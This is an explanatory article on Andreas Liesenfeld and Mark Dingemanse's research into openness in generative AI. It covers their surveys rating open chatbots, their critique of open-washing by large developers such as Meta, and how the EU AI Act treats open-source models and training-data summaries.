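# Andreas Liesenfeld on open-washing and measuring openness in generative AI

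## From conversation research to the first survey of open ChatGPT alternatives, 2022–2023

Andreas Liesenfeld is an assistant professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, who studies language technology and how societies assess and regulate it. Since 2023, much of his work has concerned openness in generative AI, systems that produce text or images on request. Many developers call their systems "open" or "open source". These labels matter because they suggest that outsiders can inspect a system, build on it and check its maker's claims. With the linguist Mark Dingemanse and other colleagues, Liesenfeld has developed a method for testing such labels against public evidence, component by component. They have used it to argue that several large companies engage in open-washing, which means claiming credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need to examine the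 system.

Liesenfeld's profile at Radboud University lists his background as natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), field research and macroeconomics. He now studies the regulatory and economic implications of new language technologies, and develops open source research software with the Netherlands eScience Center. In 2023 he and his colleagues launched a public tracker of open chatbots, which the European Open-Source AI Index has since replaced. According to Radboud University's *How open is generative AI?*, the Dutch Research Council gave the index project a grant in 2025 to develop tools for critical AI literacy in education and policy-making. That year the jury of the Huibregtsen Prize, a Dutch award for research of value to society, chose the project as one of six nominees from 28 candidates.

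### Conversation as evidence

Before ChatGPT, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse studied how people talk to one another. They used conversational corpora, which are collections of recorded everyday talk with transcripts that show who said what and when. *From text to talk* (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2022) drew on such data from 63 languages in 26 language families. This was possible because a worldwide movement to document languages has made more and more of these recordings available.

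Dingemanse and Liesenfeld start from the premise that language has its original home in informal social interaction. Recordings of conversation hold evidence about that interaction that writing mostly loses. They show how speakers take turns, how long the gaps between turns last (often a fraction of a second), and how one utterance sets up the next, as a question sets up an answer. They also show what people do by talking, such as inviting, complaining or agreeing. A news article or an encyclopaedia entry has one voice and no record of timing. An engineer who designs a voice assistant from such texts has no data on how long a pause may last before it becomes awkward, or on what listeners do while somebody else is speaking. The two researchers describe conversational corpora as a largely untapped resource and want language technology to use them as its empirical foundation.

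*Building and curating conversational corpora for diversity-aware language science and technology* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse 2022) describes how to assemble and check such corpora, with resources from 67 languages and varieties. It also examines what the material reveals about automatic speech recognition. A year later, the pair and their Radboud colleague Alianda Lopez tested five major commercial speech recognisers on natural conversation in six languages. Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words people actually said. Recognisers do well on clean recordings of a single speaker, but on conversation Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) found error rates that they call "abysmal". Overlapping speech was a central difficulty, and recognition suffered most for conversational words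 such as "oh" or "mm-hm", which people use to steer an exchange. The results gave the 2022 argument some practical support, at least for the products on sale at the time.

As far as Liesenfeld and his colleagues have explained it, the link between this research and chatbots was the question of why ChatGPT feels like someone to talk to. In *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise*, Radboud University's press release for their first survey, they attribute ChatGPT's fluency largely to human labour in a late stage of training, which trims the model's output until it sounds docile and conversational. They add that open models would let researchers study why people are so susceptible to the suggestion of real interaction. OpenAI had described this training stage only in outline and had not released the data, so researchers trying to explain the impression ChatGPT makes lacked the most relevant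 evidence.

### What a chatbot consists of

Building a chatbot takes two rounds of training, and each leaves behind materials that a developer can publish or withhold. The first round needs a very large body of text. The international BigScience collaboration trained its model BLOOM on almost 500 datasets, totalling 1.6 terabytes, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. During training, a program repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in the text and adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its predictions. BLOOM has 176 billion weights. This round produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but has no particular tendency to answer a question.

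Instruction tuning produces that tendency. Developers collect example requests with good answers, and often ask people to rate competing answers from the model. They use the ratings to build a reward function that scores new output roughly as the raters would, then adjust the model's weights so that its output scores higher. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Radboud University's *Generative AI and research integrity*, a guide for scholars first released in April 2024, the aim is output that seems "helpful, confident, chatty and inoffensive".

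A complete release would therefore include the text used to train the base model, the examples and ratings used for tuning, the weights after each round, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, documentation of all this, and a licence for every item. If a developer publishes only the final weights, people can run and adapt the model on their own machines, but they cannot tell from the weights what text went into it or whom the developer paid to rate its answers.

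In ordinary software, the term "open source" has had a fairly settled meaning since the late 1990s. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains a definition and approves the licences that meet it. These licences let anyone inspect the source code, use it for any purpose, change it and pass it on, so a licence that permits research but forbids commercial use does not qualify. Programmers write source code in a readable form, and other software turns it into instructions a machine can run. Open-source licensing works because this code gives a competent programmer most of what they need to understand a program and rebuild it. No single file in a language model does this. The training code may be short and reveal little, since most of the model's behaviour comes from the data, and people cannot simply read the weights, which hold the effect of that data.

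### Fifteen alternatives to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a blog post and no technical documentation. Within about half a year, other developers had released rivals, many of which they described as open source. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) assessed how much these developers had made public. They presented the short paper at a conference on conversational user interfaces in Eindhoven in July 2023, with results current as of June.

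Liesenfeld and his co-authors searched academic search engines and code repositories for systems that combined a large language model with RLHF and aimed to be open. The openness requirement ruled out Google's Bard, which was as proprietary as ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Bing, which passed requests on to an OpenAI model. Small and unfinished projects could qualify if they were open, had sufficient documentation and carried an open source licence. The team judged 15 projects on 13 features.

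| Area | Features |
|---|---|
| Availability | Source code; base model data; base model weights; tuning data; tuned weights |
| Documentation | Licence; code; architecture; preprint; peer-reviewed paper; datasheet |
| Access methods | Software package; API |

A preprint is a paper that its authors post before peer review. A datasheet is a structured document describing how someone collected, selected and processed a dataset. An API is an interface through which other programs can send requests to the model. Each project received a rating of open, partial or closed for each feature. For licensing, only a true open source licence for the whole system counted as open. A more restrictive or incomplete licence counted as partial, and an unclear legal situation counted as closed.

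The separate ratings let someone choosing a model consult only the one that matters for their purpose, or add them up into an overall score, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse explained in a later talk, which the Open Source Initiative's *Opening up ChatGPT* summarises. All the ratings concern disclosure, so a fully documented system with poor training data would do well in the survey. The authors expressly left performance to the many existing leaderboards.

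All 15 projects were considerably more open than ChatGPT, but their openness varied widely. The two most open had larger organisations behind them. xmtf, from the BigScience workshop, builds on the BLOOMZ and mT0 models and was sponsored by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. For Open Assistant, the group LAION recruited volunteers to write and rate the tuning data, which it then published. Most of the rest were small projects that offered source code and little else, though the authors saw some value in them as a way for newcomers to learn how the technology works. Several projects were less open than they first appeared, and many of those merely put a wrapper around a closed model.

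The most common weakness was that projects built on someone else's base model and inherited its training data, often undocumented text scraped from the web and of doubtful legality. A small team in that position cannot describe the data even if it wants to. At best half of the projects shared their tuning data, which is used to make a chatbot follow instructions and takes annotators' labour to produce. The shortage hurts smaller research groups most, since they can rarely afford their own annotators.

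Scientific documentation was rarer still. A few projects had a preprint, but none of the 15 had a peer-reviewed paper. Liesenfeld and colleagues treat this as a way to escape scrutiny. The lack of peer-reviewed papers seems partly excusable, because the projects had appeared within the previous six months and peer review often takes longer. The criticism applies more strongly to companies that announce a system in a blog post and plan no paper.

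Some developers got around the shortage of tuning data by having an existing chatbot produce it. The makers of Baize, a dataset and family of models, had ChatGPT hold conversations with itself, starting from questions posted on online knowledge bases. Liesenfeld and his colleagues describe this as drawing on the human labour already embodied in the source model, and they considered its effects at scale unknown. The practice also complicated licensing. Baize's makers released their data for research only and prohibited commercial use, which Liesenfeld and his colleagues suggest was probably because the data derived from someone else's system. The Technology Innovation Institute then used Baize material in its Falcon models, which were among the most popular open models of the time, and advertised them as ready for "research and commercial utilization".

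Liesenfeld and colleagues call this a direct violation of Baize's terms. That is their reading of two sets of published conditions, and they cite no court ruling. Even so, the case shows why users can learn so little from a finished model's licence. A firm that downloads Falcon sees that commercial use is permitted, but it may never have heard of the dataset behind the model whose terms prohibit that use. Such a prohibition alone would disqualify an ordinary program as open source.

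Because new models were appearing every month, the authors saw the paper mainly as a call to keep track of them. The project's public repository, *Opening up ChatGPT — openness leaderboard*, held a live table of the ratings and the data files behind them. Outsiders could contribute corrections and new entries.

### The case for openness in science

The survey starts from the view that scientists should not depend on tools that a company can change or remove at will. The main example is Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. OpenAI had offered it as a free limited beta since 2021, and researchers had built experiments on it. In March 2023 the company ended support with three days' notice, so others could no longer rerun those experiments on the same model. Liesenfeld and his co-authors count at least 100 research papers whose reproducibility this undercut.

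The count comes from a search for a model name in the ACL Anthology, the archive of papers in computational linguistics. The same search term produced more than 150 preprints and more than 800 entries in Google Scholar. A paper can mention the model without its main result depending on it, so the figure only roughly indicates how widely researchers had come to rely on one company's product. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) give a larger figure in *The current state of open source AI*, where they state that OpenAI's withdrawal of a dozen language models in January 2024 made more than a thousand papers impossible to reproduce. They cite the 2023 survey, which predates the withdrawal, and do not explain how they arrived at the number.

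Whatever the exact totals, the problem is real, and researchers can avoid it by using a model they can download. They can keep a copy, state which version they used and run the same experiment years later. They need only the weights for this, so the Codex case is an argument against depending on remote access but does not by itself show that developers should publish their training data.

The reason for wanting the training data is different, since without it nobody can say what a result means. Dingemanse gave an example in Radboud University's 2024 press release *'Open-washing' generative AI*. OpenAI had reported that its model could pass the bar exam. Dingemanse argued that whether this is impressive depends on what was in the training data, because a model that has already processed the questions and answers is in effect sitting an open-book exam. The same argument applies to any test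 whose material circulates in public, but much less to a problem that nobody had solved before the model did.

Liesenfeld and colleagues also appeal to the history of their field. AlexNet, the image recognition system that set off the current wave of machine learning, owed its strength to 3.2 million human-labelled images collected by Princeton computer scientists. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed half a century of measurements openly deposited in the Protein Data Bank. But academic researchers have often been poor at sharing their data and code. Liesenfeld and colleagues cite a survey of 400 AI papers by Gundersen and Kjensmo, which found that about a third shared their test data and 8 per cent their source code. Only one paper shared its training, validation and test data along with its results. Withholding data and code was thus common in AI research well before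 ChatGPT, and corporate secrecy only partly explains it.

In teaching, openness lets students examine how a system was built instead of only trying out prompts. In the 2023 press release, Dingemanse declared ChatGPT "unfit for responsible use in research and teaching", saying it has no notion of meaning, authorship or attribution. He argued that people can at least inspect how open models work before they decide. Openness also supports accountability, as researchers who could inspect large image datasets have documented ethical problems in them, in some cases leading to a dataset's withdrawal. Outsiders cannot audit training data or the working conditions of the people who rate a model's answers if a company keeps these private.

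Companies sometimes defend secrecy on safety grounds. Liesenfeld and his co-authors call this a pretext that is hard to take seriously while the companies' own public products cause harm, and Dingemanse has said that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems such as confabulation, biased output and spam. These objections accuse the companies of hypocrisy more than they answer the safety argument. The survey does not address the point that no one can recall model weights once they are on the internet, which could be right even if a company is careless with its own product.

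The authors write that open data will not prevent the harm that comes from deploying language models thoughtlessly, or settle whether developers may scrape copyrighted text from the web. Sharing a dataset openly does not resolve doubts about its legality. They also note that the most prominent open base models and datasets of the time, including BLOOM, had not gone through rigorous peer review or an audit of their data. In their account, openness makes original research and outside checks possible, but someone still has to do that work. They want universities and funders to give far more credit to researchers who trace where data comes from and what harm it does.

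In 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote again about the uses of open systems, this time including conversation research. They wrote that open models and data make possible methods such as searching actual training data for bias and studying AI in the tradition of conversation analysis, which closely examines recorded interaction.

The university guide of April 2024 turns the same reasoning into rules for scholars. Dingemanse wrote it for the Faculty of Arts, and comments from several colleagues, including Liesenfeld, shaped the text. Its first principle is that scholars should not use generative AI unless they can do so honestly, scrupulously, transparently, independently and responsibly, the five virtues of the Dutch code for research integrity. The guide advises those who do use it to choose models that are as open as possible and run them locally. Radboud University cites the 2023 survey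 in support of this recommendation. Scholars should also record their prompts, the model version and the date whenever they generate output for research.

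## The 2024 study of open-washing and weights-only releases

The 2023 survey dealt mostly with small projects. Over the following year, Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI also released models they described as open or open source. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined 46 systems with such labels and concluded that several of the largest developers were open-washing. They presented the study in June 2024 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

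Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accuse companies of open-washing when they let people download a model's weights but keep most of the rest private. Such companies gain a reputation for openness by releasing the part of the system that outsiders can learn least from. In *Towards meaningful open AI*, Liesenfeld (2024) names Meta, Mistral and Microsoft as companies that regularly do this. For the term "open-washing", he and Dingemanse cite a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker on how large technology companies profit from talk of openness. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) returned to the argument in the journal Nature with *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, writing that claims about open AI are often imprecise and distract from how few companies dominate the industry. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse ask the narrower question of what each developer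 has published.

### Release by blog post

Most of the models in question first appeared in what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call a "release by blogpost". The company announces the model on its own website, calls it open, and includes a table comparing its scores on standard tests with those of a few competitors. The table looks like the results section of a scientific paper, but the company chose the tests and the competitors, and the announcement comes with little technical documentation and no peer review. Journalists then repeat the label. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, both Wired and Fortune called it open source in their headlines.

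The two researchers call this practice "little more than pseudoscience". That seems harsh when the weights are available, because outsiders can then run the same tests. But without the training data, they cannot find out whether the model was trained on the test questions.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that open-washing harms smaller developers, who find it harder to fund truly open projects when a large company gets the same credit for less work. They say it also harms researchers, who cannot take apart and modify a system that its maker advertised as open source, and the public, who get products designed to impress but no way to understand them. They compare this with what happened to fair trade coffee, which began as a grassroots effort to get farmers better terms. Multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé adopted the label, and the standards behind it weakened.

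The ratings do not measure how large these harms are. The authors did find that some smaller developers had stopped building their own models and were adapting Meta's or Mistral's instead. That fits their account, but the cost of training a model, which they also discuss, could explain it equally well.

### How the ratings work

The researchers found text generators by searching the web for systems marketed with the term "open source". They rated each one on 14 features, the 13 from the 2023 survey plus the model card, a standard summary of how a model works and how its makers trained and tested it. The licence is now grouped with the access features, so five features concern availability, six documentation, and three access and licensing.

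Anyone may propose a rating of open, partial or closed, with a link to the evidence. An expert reviews the proposal before publication. Only information from the system's makers counts. This procedure makes each rating easy to check and dispute, but it also means that raters largely accept the documentation as given. It does not include retraining a model to check whether the published code and data produce it.

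The criteria for three of the features are as follows.

| Feature | Open | Partial | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model data | Outsiders can inspect all of it | Outsiders can inspect some of it | Outsiders can inspect none of it |
| Base model weights | The makers share the weights, and the training procedure is fully open to inspection | The makers do not fully share the weights, or the procedure is not fully open | The makers share neither |
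| Licence | An approved open source licence or a responsible AI licence covers the whole system | Such a licence covers only part of it | The licence is unclear or of neither kind |

A responsible AI licence lets people use a model and pass it on but forbids certain harmful uses. If a system has several licences, the raters go by the most restrictive one.

### BloomZ and Llama 2

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrated the method on BloomZ and Llama 2, two chat models whose makers had called them open source. BloomZ is an instruction-tuned version of BigScience's BLOOM, and Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023.

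| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | For training, tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Base model data | Documented in great detail | Described in the vaguest terms |
| Base model weights | Free to download | Behind a consent form |
| Tuning data | xP3, a documented public collection of prompts | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Tuned weights | Free to download | On request |
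| Code documentation | Thorough and maintained | None, as the code is closed |
| Architecture | Several scientific papers and a code repository | Less detail, spread over websites and a preprint |
| Preprint | Several, detailed on data and tuning | One, vague on both |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Several, including one on the carbon footprint of training | None |
| Model card | Detailed, with references to further documents | Minimal, with nothing on training data |
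| Datasheet | Yes | None |
| Software package | None | None |
| API | Through a service called Petals | Behind a sign-up form |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the code, a responsible AI licence for the weights | Meta's own Community Licence |

The largest gap concerns data. Meta described its training text as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and added that none of it came from Meta's own products. Nobody could audit a dataset from this description. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse believe Meta chose the wording to limit its legal exposure, though they infer that motive from the wording itself.

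Both licences restrict harmful uses, but they differ subtly on disclosure. BloomZ's licence requires people who publish the model's output to state clearly that a machine wrote it, while Meta's only forbids them to present the output as human work. A user who says nothing about who or what wrote the text would therefore break BloomZ's terms but probably not Meta's.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that Llama 2 and Llama 3 are at best open-weights models. In a guide written that October for the European Open Source AI Index, Dingemanse (2024) extended this conclusion to Llama 3.1.

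### The rankings of 2024

The full survey covered 40 text generators and six image generators, with OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed systems for comparison. Gibney's (2024) Nature news report, *Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open*, gave the ratings of six text generators on five of the features.

| Model (developer) | Code | Base data | Base weights | Preprint | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
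| BloomZ (BigScience) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partial |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct (Mistral AI) | Partial | Closed | Open | Partial | Open |
| Orca 2 (Microsoft) | Closed | Closed | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Gemma 7B Instruct (Google) | Partial | Closed | Partial | Closed | Closed |
| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta) | Closed | Closed | Partial | Closed | Partial |

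OLMo, from a non-profit research institute in Seattle, came first. According to *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it had 12 open ratings and one partial, and lacked only a peer-reviewed paper. BloomZ and LLM360's AmberChat were also near the top. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere all ranked low, as did many systems built on their models. Falcon-40B-Instruct, from the Technology Innovation Institute, had two open ratings and five partial. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had no open ratings.

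For roughly the bottom third of the table, developers had shared the weights and little or nothing else. About half of the text generators came with no information on training data beyond generic phrases. Companies were also secretive about instruction tuning, which many people in the field regard as the key to a good chatbot. Peer-reviewed papers had become so rare that the authors describe them as almost completely out of fashion.

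Most image generators have no instruction tuning, so the researchers replaced two features for these systems. They rated whether developers disclose how they watermark images and how they block unwanted requests. A developer that says it does not watermark its images gets an open rating for watermarking, because the survey measures disclosure. Stable Diffusion was far more open than the other five image generators, some of which build on it. Its training images came from the public LAION collection, where outside researchers found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes in an audit.

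### From ratings to a score

To rank the systems, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse count an open rating as 1 point, a partial one as 0.5 and a closed one as 0, and add up all 14. OLMo thus scored 12.5, or 89 per cent of the maximum. An invented example shows how much depends on the method of counting. Suppose a company releases a chatbot with these ratings:

- **Open:** tuned weights and licence.
- **Partial:** base weights, architecture, preprint, model card and package.
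- **Closed:** the other seven features, including both kinds of training data.

The open ratings give 2 points and the partial ones 2.5, so the model scores 4.5 out of 14, or 32 per cent. A regulator who cares most about training data might double the weight of the two features that cover it. Both are closed, so the model still has 4.5 points, but the maximum rises to 16 and the score falls to 28 per cent.

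Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also suggest dividing the scale into bands, like those on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. With seven equal bands from A to G, this change of weights would move the invented model from E to F. If the regulator looked only at the licence, however, it would count as open.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse regard such single-feature tests as one of the most effective methods of open-washing. A company can put an approved licence on the weights, which are the hardest part to interpret, and gain the benefits of open source status. That status was about to bring legal benefits too, since the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, exempted open source models from some documentation duties. They also warn that any score can be gamed. They expect companies to lobby for the features that are easiest to satisfy to count for more, and they describe their own diagram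 of scoring methods as both a manual for lobbyists and a means to counter them.

### Weak points in the method

The equal weighting of features is debatable. A peer-reviewed paper counts as much as all of the base model's training data. A developer gets three points for posting a full preprint, publishing a peer-reviewed paper and releasing a software package, but two for opening the data from both rounds of training. The authors explain that they weighted the features equally for simplicity and transparency, and that others may weight them differently.

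The weighting matters less at the ends of the table than in the middle. If the two data features counted double, OLMo's score would rise only from 89 to 91 per cent. No weighting could give Llama 3 more than 50 per cent, since it had no open ratings. The order could easily change among models with mixed ratings, such as Mistral's.

Another problem is that the criteria for base weights combine the release of the weights with disclosure of the training procedure. Read strictly, they would allow an open rating only if both were fully available. Yet in Gibney's table, Mistral 7B-Instruct is rated open for base weights, even though its training data is rated closed and its code only partly open. The raters seem to have considered only the weights. Applied as written, the criteria would also penalise a developer twice for the same secrecy, because other features already cover code, data and architecture.

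Responsible AI licences are harder to classify. In 2023 only a true open source licence counted as open, but the 2024 criteria also accept responsible AI licences. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes these licences as combining free use and redistribution with restrictions on behaviour. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider them more suitable than classic licences for any system above the AI Act's lowest risk category. That is a reasonable view of safety, but a licence that forbids some uses does not meet the definition of open source software.

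According to the European Open Source AI Index, BloomZ's licence "imposes some limitations". Dingemanse acknowledges in his guide that neither BloomZ nor Llama is fully under an approved open source licence, but he still calls BloomZ's claim to be open source well-founded. The claim holds up if open source means that outsiders can examine how the system was made, but both models fail the traditional licence test.

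Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that even the most open developers usually describe their training data instead of sharing it, sometimes because of licensing restrictions. The descriptions often include little detail about how the developers filtered the text or fed it into training, and some models go through several rounds of training that are difficult to reconstruct. A model can therefore receive an open rating for data on the basis of good documentation. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that they are "only scraping the surface" in assessing training data. This is a serious limitation because they consider data the area where openness lags furthest behind and matters most.

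They also accept that some data should stay private at first. If a dataset might contain images of child sexual abuse, experts should examine it privately before anyone publishes it. They do not think this excuses a company from disclosure once it releases a finished product, especially one it advertises as open source. They write that companies tend to dismiss complete disclosure as unrealistic and then treat releasing the weights as the only alternative, and they call this form of openness "homeopathic". They want regulators to reward the many possible degrees of openness between complete disclosure and weights-only release.

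### Meta's defence of the label

Meta made the strongest claims to the term "open source". It introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model" and used almost the same words for Llama 3. In the Llama 2 announcement, it also pointed to more than a decade of exploratory research and open source work.

Meta did not respond when Gibney asked for comment on the study. Google replied that it chooses its words precisely and calls Gemma "open", not "open source", because existing open source concepts do not always fit AI systems. This reply addresses only complaints about the term "open source", while Liesenfeld's definition of open-washing also covers "open".

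Meta gave its fullest answer in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open source AI that requires information about training data. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition," according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Meta said earlier definitions do not capture the complexity of current models. It also said that the restrictions in Llama's licence were meant to prevent harmful use, and that it was being cautious about sharing details of its training data while laws such as California's were still developing.

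Meta was right that the field had no settled definition of open source AI when it released Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse likewise think that the old software definition is not enough for AI. But in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative argues that the Llama 3 licences fail even the software definition, so they can be rejected without a new one. Guardrails may be a good reason to restrict what people do with a model, as the makers of BloomZ also believed, but a licence with such restrictions is not open source in the established sense.

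Meta has since become more careful with the term. According to an April 2025 Euronews report quoted by the Open Source Initiative, Meta called its Llama 4 models open weight after criticism that they did not meet the Initiative's definition. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that the company might release less.

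Meta introduced a new family of models in April 2026 with *Introducing Muse Spark*, and has decided case by case whether to release the weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, an approved open source licence. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, wrote that Meta was "open sourcing the model weights", while the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) called the whole model open source. The model would count as open source if judged by its licence alone, regardless of what Meta had disclosed about the data. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that when Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September, Meta would not say whether it planned to release the weights.

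On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion weights. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta consistently uses the term "open-weight", which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had recommended for such releases. The weights come under Meta's own licence, whose commercial terms let "many developers" use them free of charge. Meta again announced the model in a blog post, which covers hardware, safety tests and licence terms but does not describe the training data.

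## The dispute over what counts as open source AI, 2024–2026

The February 2024 draft of the European Union's AI Act would exempt developers from some documentation duties if they released a model under a free and open licence. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected more companies to call their models open source to avoid scrutiny. They also expected lobbyists to focus on the remaining duties, above all a public summary of the training data. The draft required only that this summary be "sufficiently detailed" and left the template to the new AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models.

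### The licence as a pressure point

Legislators and open source groups started from the licence when they approached AI, as they had with ordinary software. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object that this gives lobbyists a "single pressure point", because a company could qualify as open by licensing only the weights.

Their comparison with fair trade coffee suggests how companies might exploit it. They cite the sociologist Daniel Jaffee, who found that large companies took over the fair trade movement mainly by diluting its standards. The comparison is imperfect because private organisations ran fair trade certification, whereas the AI Act is a statute, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what it means. But the Commission writes the guidelines and templates that fill in the details, and companies can lobby over those.

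Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use "meaningful openness" for the range between complete disclosure, or "radical" openness, and the "homeopathic" release of weights alone. The right amount of openness depends on the use. Universities might want a radically open system for research and teaching, while a developer working with sensitive data might share less and add technical privacy protections. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do not say how much disclosure is enough to be meaningful, so a legislator could not simply copy their proposal into law.

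### The exemption in the final law

The final Act kept the exemption. The table lists the duties of providers, the companies or groups that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. It is based on the European Commission's *General FAQ* and *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as it stood in July 2026.

| Duty | Open source model | Open source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
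| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Does not apply | Applies |

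The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Providers give it to the authorities only on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. The public would never have seen it, so the exemption mostly deprives regulators and business customers of information. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared that open source status would also help companies escape scientific scrutiny. They seem to have overstated this effect, since the only document scientists can read is the training-data summary, which every provider must publish.

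The European Commission kept the copyright and summary duties for a reason close to the researchers' argument. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

Besides the licence, the exemption requires the provider to publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The usage information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and what a developer needs to build it into a product. The provider does not have to release training code or data. The exemption thus depends on more than one feature, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wanted, but a company that releases little beyond its weights can still qualify.

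The guidelines are stricter about the licence. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution or requires separate terms once a product exceeds a certain number of users. The Commission also rules out models that commercial users must pay for, even if academics get them free. Meta's Muse Spark Open may not meet this condition, since its licence offers free commercial use only to "many developers".

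Yet the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions meant to protect public safety or fundamental rights. A responsible AI licence like the one on BloomZ might therefore qualify, although it fails the traditional licence test. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could take a narrower view.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The law exempts ordinary open models because they help research and innovation and their published parts provide some transparency. Neither benefit makes a very capable model less likely to damage public health, security or fundamental rights, so its provider has the same duties whether or not the model is open.

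Soofi S, a German model from a publicly funded consortium, uses about 3.2 billion weights for each token (a word or word fragment) and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). By a common estimate of six operations per active weight per token, its training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. That is above the 10²³ at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, but about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Quite capable models can therefore qualify for the exemption, though the largest ones cannot.

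The rules also leave a gap for systems built on another developer's model. A developer who adapts a model becomes a provider only after changing it substantially, which the Commission generally takes to mean using more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Even then, the new summary needs to cover only the data used for the change. Developers of most of the chatbots in the 2023 and 2024 surveys that were built on an undocumented base model would probably not have to publish their own summaries.

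### Enforcement and the training-data summaries

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to recall them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

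The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began, publishing the amending regulation on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not affect the August start of enforcement for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission's edition of the Act shows no change to Article 53.

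The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies, according to the compliance news service GRIP.

The training-data summary is the part of this regime that outsiders can check. In July 2025 the European Commission released a six-page form for it with the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers describe the model and the types of data it learned from. They then list their sources, which may include public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and text generated by other models. They must also name the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The last part covers how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed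 illegal content.

The Act calls for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed, mainly to help people enforce their rights. The summary might show a newspaper that a company scraped its site heavily, but it probably wouldn't help a researcher find out whether a particular exam was in a model's training data.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 measures for judging the quality of these summaries. Its criteria come from earlier research on technical documentation and data quality. Each summary gets one grade for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and another for usefulness (accessibility and ease of understanding). Of the measures, 46 concern scraped data and 30 concern the document as a whole, so a provider can lose marks for a summary that is hard to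 find or read.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports that the three researchers' extensive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Of the five, only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus received top grades, which the researchers took as evidence that a small team could do the work. One of the researchers, Dick Blankvoort, also works at the European Open Source AI Index, so the assessment is not entirely independent of Liesenfeld's group.

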